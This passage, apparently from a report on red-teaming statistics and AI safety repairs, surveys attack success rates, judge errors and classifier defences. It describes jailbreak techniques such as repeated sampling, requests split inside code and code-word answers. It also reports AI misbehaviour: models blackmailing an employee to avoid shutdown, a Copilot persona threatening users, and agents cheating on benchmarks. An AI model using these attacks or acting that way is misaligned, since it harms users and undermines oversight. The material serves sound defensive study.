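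An adaptive campaign may still provide more evidence than a large benchmark if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is acceptable.

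A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a test is good. Developers also need to try their methods on a model that they know has the problem, which is called a positive control. An unprotected version of the model, which CSET suggests including, could serve this purpose. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Even a good control will overstate the value of the test if the real target behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

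*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) shows how much adaptive testing can add. It tested both models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. The models resisted most attacks and blocked almost all of those that only disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from attacks that repeatedly adjusted to the model's answers.

A count of failed attacks can't rule out success by a better attacker. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed, and warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failures would put the success rate of similar attempts below about one in 2,000, but the rule doesn't apply to approaches nobody tried.

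Kaur works for APIsec, a security company, so has a professional interest in how people test AI. The formulas are old and anyone can check them. The assumptions deserve more caution, because Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them, and the limit of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about cost. The main calculations also hold only if the trials are independent. The exact figures don't affect the broad conclusion that ordinary benchmarks can reveal a lot about failures at a rate of 1% and very little about those at a rate of one in 10,000.

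### Estimating failures too rare to see

Kaur's limit applies to testers who send prompts and count failures. Developers can sometimes do better because they can look inside the model.

Generative models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

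Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling:

1. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely.
2. They collected answers from the altered model, and a judge marked the harmful ones.
3. They gave each harmful answer a weight, which was the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the altered model would.
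4. They added up the weights and divided by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. By weighting answers this way, Angell and colleagues could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. OpenAI used much the same idea when it reweighted the pictures for DALL·E 2.

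Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model, because they have no access to its internal activity. An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to others. The researchers found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

To account for variation between requests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, measured how likely each request was to cause a failure, even if it had not yet caused one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they showed that the highest probabilities followed a regular upward trend as the number of requests increased, so they could extend the trend beyond the test. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that later requests will resemble the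 tested ones and that users won't adapt, which is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for determined attackers.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A red team could therefore correctly report either that the model resists 99% of attempts or that it fails against most attackers who try 100 times.

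Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a Gray Swan test in which strong prompt injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would have been about 99%.

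The likely reason is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per attempt on half of their goals and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker will have achieved only about 43% of them, instead of the 63% expected if every goal had a 1% chance.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this variation in the chance of success between requests and uses it to predict results for larger numbers of attempts. When N is large, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^−α. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of what it was. A low α means that many requests have almost no chance of success. From 100 attempts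 per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

They also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt isn't always the better one after repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A developer that compared only first attempts would have misjudged which method was more dangerous when an attacker can keep trying.

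The number of attempts can also affect how different two models look. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results for a test in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a tenfold difference. For a single attempt, the figure for Sol was 3.1%, and comparing that with the 15-attempt figure for Opus 5 would make the two models look nearly equal.

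### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must describe things it makes sense to compare. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure what it is meant to.

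Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded against Llama 2, an older Meta model, for 89% of harmful requests, while an established method called GCG succeeded for 31%. But the new method collected 392 answers to each request under different settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got only one answer. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 was harmful.

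To find out how much of the difference came from the extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 49 settings, which mostly varied how randomly the model chose its words, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose considerably with more randomness. Some requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of success, and 49 attempts were often enough for at least one to succeed.

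The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, then tried simple repetition as an attack. They sent 160 harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very random setting and with no jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition to count as effective. Llama 2 is old, but comparing attacks given different numbers of attempts would be a problem with any model.

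Some studies fail the second condition because their "harmful" requests are not harmful. In the 17-method comparison, one request in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules and found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are little evidence of how safe either model is.

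Even a fair comparison needs many prompts. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%, so a developer could halve a failure rate and see no clear improvement in its test results.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The success rate also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers that two Llama models had produced under a GCG attack. One judge looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human judge put it at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

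All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of which were failed attacks. But they were least reliable on the successful attacks, which mattered most, and disagreed on 39 of the 48 answers that the human counted as successes.

Two of the judges gave opposite results on which model was safer. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave Llama 2 the higher attack success rate, 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, partly because it missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%, because it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the second difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

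Judges can disagree about a response without either being mistaken. When asked to write fake news, one model produced an obviously absurd story about pirates, which some judges flagged and others treated as a parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model complied with the request and whether the result could cause harm. A study can reasonably measure either, but readers need to know which. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

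The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. The human labels came from one person, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth.

A simple formula shows how a judge's mistakes change the result:

judged rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

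In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless answers, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer even though the two are equally safe.

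False alarms cause the most trouble when real failures are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, and about 11 of every 12 flagged answers will be harmless. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm. If a model gives 100 harmless answers, this judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them.

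*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that makes many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that most judges get right, so the judges would probably be more accurate in an ordinary test. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

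Using more or better judges helps less than one might expect. The same study found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a majority vote adds little when judges share the same errors. Stronger models were less biased, but one still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers it was comparing. Reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

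If people check a sample of the verdicts, they can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Rearranging the formula gives:

true rate = (judged rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks, wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and reports a success rate of 5%, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. The sample used to estimate these error rates has to come from the same models and attacks, since the judge may make different mistakes on others.

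A result of no failures is also weaker evidence if the judge misses failures. In Wan and colleagues' test, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks, so it caught about 56%. If a judge with that detection rate found no failures in 520 answers, the upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 1% instead of 0.57%.

### What a report has to state

Readers can make these calculations only if the developer publishes the numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None reported how closely related the trials were.

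Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. But the company had collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses would be closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts that could produce one.

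Developers also differ in whether they report results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results for up to 100 or 200 attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

Kaur, Chouldechova and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues all recommend what to report. Taken together, their advice is that a developer should state:

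- the type of harm and the threat model, along with the version of the model, its settings and its safeguards
- how the testers worked, including their instructions, which can affect the success rate by themselves
- what counted as one trial, how many trials there were and exactly how many failed
- how many answers the testers collected for each prompt, and how similar the prompts were
- how many attempts an attacker could make at each goal, with separate results for one attempt and for many
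- what counted as success, who or what judged it, the cutoff, and the judge's error rates for each model and type of attack
- how often the same method found a problem that the developer knew was there
- the upper bound on the failure rate, and the rarest failure the test could reliably have found

For a closed model, some of this could help attackers, but the counts and error rates reveal very little about how an attack works.

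Anthropic wrote of its Fable 5.1 model that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This is careful wording, because such a jailbreak could exist without the company having found it. How reassuring the statement is depends on how the company searched. This invented statement about a simpler test gives details a reader could use: "We sent 520 unrelated requests for help with fraud, once each, to the released product. A judge that catches nine in ten harmful answers found none. The failure rate for requests like these is probably below 0.64%. We did not test repeated or adaptive attacks, and we would probably have missed a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests."

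## What does it take to turn a finding into a fix that lasts?

In 2022 OpenAI described a successful fix for DALL·E 2. Earlier versions of the model had sometimes reproduced training images instead of creating new ones, which could infringe copyright or expose private photographs.

### Removing the cause

To measure how often an image model copied its training images, OpenAI had it generate a picture for each of 50,000 training captions, then sorted the pictures by how closely they resembled the originals. Staff checked the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred true copies, under 1% of the total.

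Nearly all the copies were simple graphics, which are easy to memorise because they contain little information. A search of the training data also found near-duplicates of every copied picture. For example, one picture might show a clock at one o'clock, while others showed the same clock at two and three. The model had therefore probably memorised designs that appeared repeatedly during training.

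The remedy was to keep one picture from each group of near-duplicates and delete the rest, but comparing every picture with every other would have meant checking hundreds of quadrillions of pairs. OpenAI instead sorted the pictures into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and made comparisons only within each cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 1,000. In a trial on part of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split by a cluster boundary. Clustering different random subsets of the data moved the boundaries, and a search using five clusterings found 97%.

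Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, since pictures of a clock at different times might help it learn to draw different times. To check, OpenAI trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the reduced dataset. Human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on less data.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the same 50,000 captions, the new model reproduced none of the training pictures the captions came from. OpenAI then compared each generated picture with the entire training dataset, in case the model had copied a different one, and again found no copies.

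The model produced no copies in 50,000 attempts, so by the rule of three, the rate for captions like these is below about one in 17,000. The result can't be luck, because the old model would have produced a few hundred copies. The test was demanding, since every prompt was the caption of a picture the model might have memorised. It did not cover deliberate attempts to extract training pictures in other ways.

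OpenAI knew the cause, could remove it without losing anything the model needed, and could check the result, because a picture either matches one in the dataset or doesn't. Demographic bias is harder to fix in all these respects. Reweighting undid the part of DALL·E 2's bias that came from OpenAI's own filter, but nobody could delete the skew throughout the rest of the data. People also disagree about what the right result is.

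### Where a developer can make a repair

Deduplication changed the training data. A developer can also change the post-training, the safety filters, the rest of the product, or the rules on who may use it. The times below are rough and depend on the model's size and how much retesting it needs.

| Place | Cost | Speed | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | High, because it usually means training the model again | Weeks or months | Can remove useful material or skew what remains |
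| Post-training | Moderate, mostly for good examples and retesting | Days or weeks | May work only on cases like the examples |
| Safety filter | Moderate to build, plus computing for every request | Days or weeks | Blocks some harmless requests and misses some disguised ones |
| Product limits | Often low | Hours or days | Leaves the model as it was and may take away useful features |
| Access | Low to set up, but costs the developer users | Almost immediate | Shuts out legitimate users and does nothing about failures among the rest |

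Where to make a fix depends on the cause of the problem. When Microsoft's red team found an outdated software component in a video-processing application, the product's developers installed a secure version and moved the component to an isolated environment without network access. The new version removed the known vulnerability, and the isolation limits what an attacker could do with another one. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that reconstructed encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces of text in them. Post-training would not have stopped this attack, because the weakness was in how the products transmitted the text.

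A developer can also make a repair in two of these places at once. Anthropic has studied a way to confine dual-use knowledge to separate modules of a model during pre-training, so that the developer can switch them on or off. In principle, the developer could then give trusted users a version with more knowledge of viruses than the public one.

### Patching the reported example

The quickest repair is to block the exact prompt someone reported. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026) describes how, in February 2024, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and the legal requirement to worship it. Copilot answered as SupremacyAGI, demanded obedience and threatened users who objected. The prompt spread quickly, and Microsoft called it an exploit and patched it within days. Copilot now keeps to its real name.

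A patch like this is worth making, because thousands of people may copy a prompt that has gone viral. But a year earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also dropped its usual character during a long conversation with a journalist and encouraged him to leave his wife. The wording was quite different, but both conversations relied on the same ability. A model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and character during pre-training, and post-training then makes it play one of them most of the time, so blocking one prompt doesn't remove the others it can play.

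Retesting with the reported prompt can't show what the chatbot learned from a repair. In the invented example of the home alarm and the crime novel, the original prompts almost always failed to get the instructions after the repair. The chatbot may have learned not to explain how to disable alarms, or it may have learned to refuse anything about burglars in novels. To find out, the tester would have to ask for the instructions in another form, such as a poem or a repair manual, and also for a harmless scene about a burglar.

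### How training on failures can teach a narrow pattern

Post-training on examples of good behaviour can have the same weakness as a patch. If the examples are all alike, the model can get them right by relying on features they share, and its behaviour elsewhere may not change.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can try to blackmail him.

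The researchers first considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover situations of this kind. They concluded that the lack of coverage was the main cause. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chats, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a job. In unfamiliar situations, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned about AI in pre-training, including from science fiction. It behaved even worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

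The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the test. They generated tens of thousands and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. For a second version, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The model did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it also tended to explain the ethical reasons.

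They then tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These were much less like the test, where the model itself faces a dilemma and has the tools to act. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
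|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on this test. But Anthropic also ran an automated audit of the models in many other situations. In that audit, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect a problem that remains.

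Released models showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved far more often in situations unlike those in its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

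The quality of the advice also made a large difference. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

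Teaching reasons and principles therefore generalized further than teaching the right action. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also see a place for direct training on narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak.

Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more cautious about how widely such training works. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments, which show that some methods generalise better than others but not that training usually generalises well. Lindsey's team now puts much of its effort into finding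 the causes of particular incidents, often by examining what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Bad behaviour can be just as narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. Researchers could get it to help by stating in the prompt that a visible grader would score the answer, a failure that ordinary safety tests would have missed.

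Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behavior far outside that task. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Developers can't reliably predict how far a fix's effects will reach, so they have to test the fixed model on cases very different from those used in training.

### Searching for repairs that generalise

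Varied tests are useful during the search for a fix as well as afterwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and social bias, in small open-weight models. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once without seeing the test examples. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, used role-play, rewording, and strings of text added to the end of a request.

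The researchers measured the improvement on each benchmark as the share of the possible gain that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes the root. Suppose a method achieves 0.8 of the possible gain against each of two kinds of jailbreak and none against the third. The ordinary average would be 0.53, but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent scores zero if its repair does nothing against one kind of attack.

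For all ten failures, the method with the highest combined score also improved results on a benchmark kept hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to larger models and, in almost every case, to open-ended, multi-turn audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The researchers detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs and excluded those runs. In one of the main forms of cheating, the agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, a shortcut that a hurried developer might also take.

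This kind of search could make repairs much cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour to propose ideas. The agents overtook the best human proposals after 6.4 hours on average, although the experts had no chance to revise them. But the method needs good benchmarks for the failure being fixed, so people still have to find new kinds of failure and work out how to measure them.

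### Breaking and fixing in rounds

One round of testing and repair is seldom enough, because a repair may fail against a new attack or cause a new problem. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through "break-fix cycles," which repeat both steps until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. Testers start each round with the repaired model, so they can look for whatever the last repair missed.

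Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the cycles covered many kinds of harm, but give no figures for how much each round achieved. They suggest that "purple teaming", or continual attack and defence, may make systems harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would. They also found that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

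Later rounds can also bring back old failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how the company watches for this by running fixed tests on each new generation of models. AI agents search for new ways to make a model misbehave, and when they find a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a test from it.

A fixed test can show that a known failure has not returned, but it becomes less informative if the developer trains on it or the model learns to recognise it. A developer that trains on every failure its testers find will have none left for an unbiased retest, so it makes sense to hold some back.

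### Filters trained on written rules

A developer can update a safety filter without retraining the main model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains filters from a written list of permitted and restricted content. They call this list a constitution too, but it is separate from the one that describes Claude's character. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic trains the filters in four steps:

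1. Staff write the rules.
2. A model without the usual training to refuse writes requests that fit the rules, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises them with jailbreaks, and an automated red team generates further attacks.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers, using these examples and a large amount of harmless material.

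The classifier that checks answers gives a new score after every token and can stop an answer partway through. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect enough real attacks. Varied examples also make the classifiers less likely to learn only one form of a dangerous request.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to show a success, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

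The prototype refused far more harmless requests than a real product could. Anthropic therefore trained a more practical version, which refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The 95% figure came from an automated test. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they are only indirect evidence for the version Anthropic could have deployed.

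#### The next version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further tests uncovered. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a long block of computer code and asked the model to put them together. Others had the model disguise its answers, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". These answers looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the output.

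Anthropic replaced the old classifiers with an "exchange classifier" instead of training the old ones on more examples of these tricks. The new classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, so it can identify what the code words refer to. This dealt with the cause, but the new system was about 50% more expensive to run than the previous one.

To save money, Anthropic then split the work between two classifiers. A cheaper one checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a better one, which decides whether to block them. The first costs about a third as much to run as the second. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the combination costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 units. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the total cost 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier's.

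The table counts serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Costs are relative to the previous system.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Rate per million queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13 | 695,000 | about 19 | 1 |
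| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | about 9 | about 1.5 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | about 9 | about 0.3 |

Testers found seven serious vulnerabilities in the two newer systems. At the previous system's rate, the same number of queries would have turned up about 15. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but the counts are small, the queries were not independent, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards for the last test. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

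The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a second stage combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score. The whole system uses less than one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier and less than 4% of that of the previous system.

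The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of all the systems tested, so in this case Anthropic improved protection while reducing over-refusal and cost. But its rules cover only the four kinds of weapon, and other harms would need their own rules and tests.

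### What a repair can break

A stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests, as Anthropic found when it repaired Fable 5's protections after the Amazon report. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to write down what is permitted as well as what is forbidden, because the classifier then learns from harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

A low average error rate can hide a serious problem for a few people. Suppose a filter for chemical weapons wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests, and one request in 1,000 concerns advanced chemistry. If all the mistakes fall on those requests, the filter blocks half of them. Most users would never notice, but a chemist would find the product almost useless.

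Published rates can also cover quite different requests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's February 2026 review of Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that the model refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context. The new classifiers' rate of 0.05% is close, but it comes from all kinds of real traffic, so comparing them reveals little. A developer needs a separate test of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones it has just learned to block.

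Repairs can also introduce new bias, as OpenAI's data filter and Google's changes to Gemini did. They can make a model less capable too, so Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following after each repair. They rejected a method if the repaired model scored clearly below the original on any of these tests, allowing for the margin of error. This catches large losses, but several small ones could go undetected and add up.

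Later training can undo a repair. People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals on purpose, and a developer might weaken an old repair by accident while teaching the model something new. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further training and that the model's behaviour continued to improve. But the further training was also meant to make the model less harmful, so this was a fairly easy test.

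The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's wellbeing in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and when researchers then trained it on harmful material, it kept more of its good behaviour than a model without the extra training. Training on broad traits may therefore improve behaviour in more situations and make the improvement last longer. A developer still has to repeat its tests after each later round of training, because the model can still lose some of its good behaviour.

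### Can some failures never be removed?

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result suggesting that some language model failures are permanent. If a model has any chance of giving an output, however small, some long enough prompt will make the model produce it.

As a simplified example of why, suppose a model can imitate either a careful assistant or a reckless one, and before the prompt the odds are a million to one in favour of the careful one. Each line of the prompt is twice as likely to appear in a conversation with the reckless assistant as in one with the careful assistant, so each line doubles the odds of the reckless one. After 20 lines the odds are about even, because 2^20 is roughly a million. If post-training made the reckless assistant 1,000 times less likely at the start, an attacker would need only ten more lines to make the odds about even again.

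The condition that the output must have some chance of appearing excludes very few outputs, because language models usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability. The assumption that a prompt can be as long as necessary is less realistic, because products limit prompt length. A separate filter may also block the prompt before the model answers. Vassilev's proof does cover filters that work by a finite set of rules, but it does not show how hard the successful prompt would be to find.

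A model can also produce harmful text without helping the person who asked for it. Anyone can make a chatbot print a dangerous recipe by putting the recipe in the prompt and asking for a copy, but they learn nothing new. If the developer has kept the necessary knowledge out of the training data, a long prompt can't easily supply it unless the attacker already has it. The theory therefore rules out a guarantee about what a model might output, but it still allows fixes that remove the most harmful help the model could give.

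Like Vassilev, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from the theory that defenders should make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as buffer overflows, a type of software vulnerability that was common in the early 2000s. Buffer overflows still exist, but better design and several layers of defence have largely brought them under control.

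Some of Anthropic's results support this view. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of its previous classifier system. They found only one for the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An amateur who can't tell which answers are wrong would get much less use out of the model. However, the second attack reduced accuracy less than the first, and someone may well find a third that reduces it even less.

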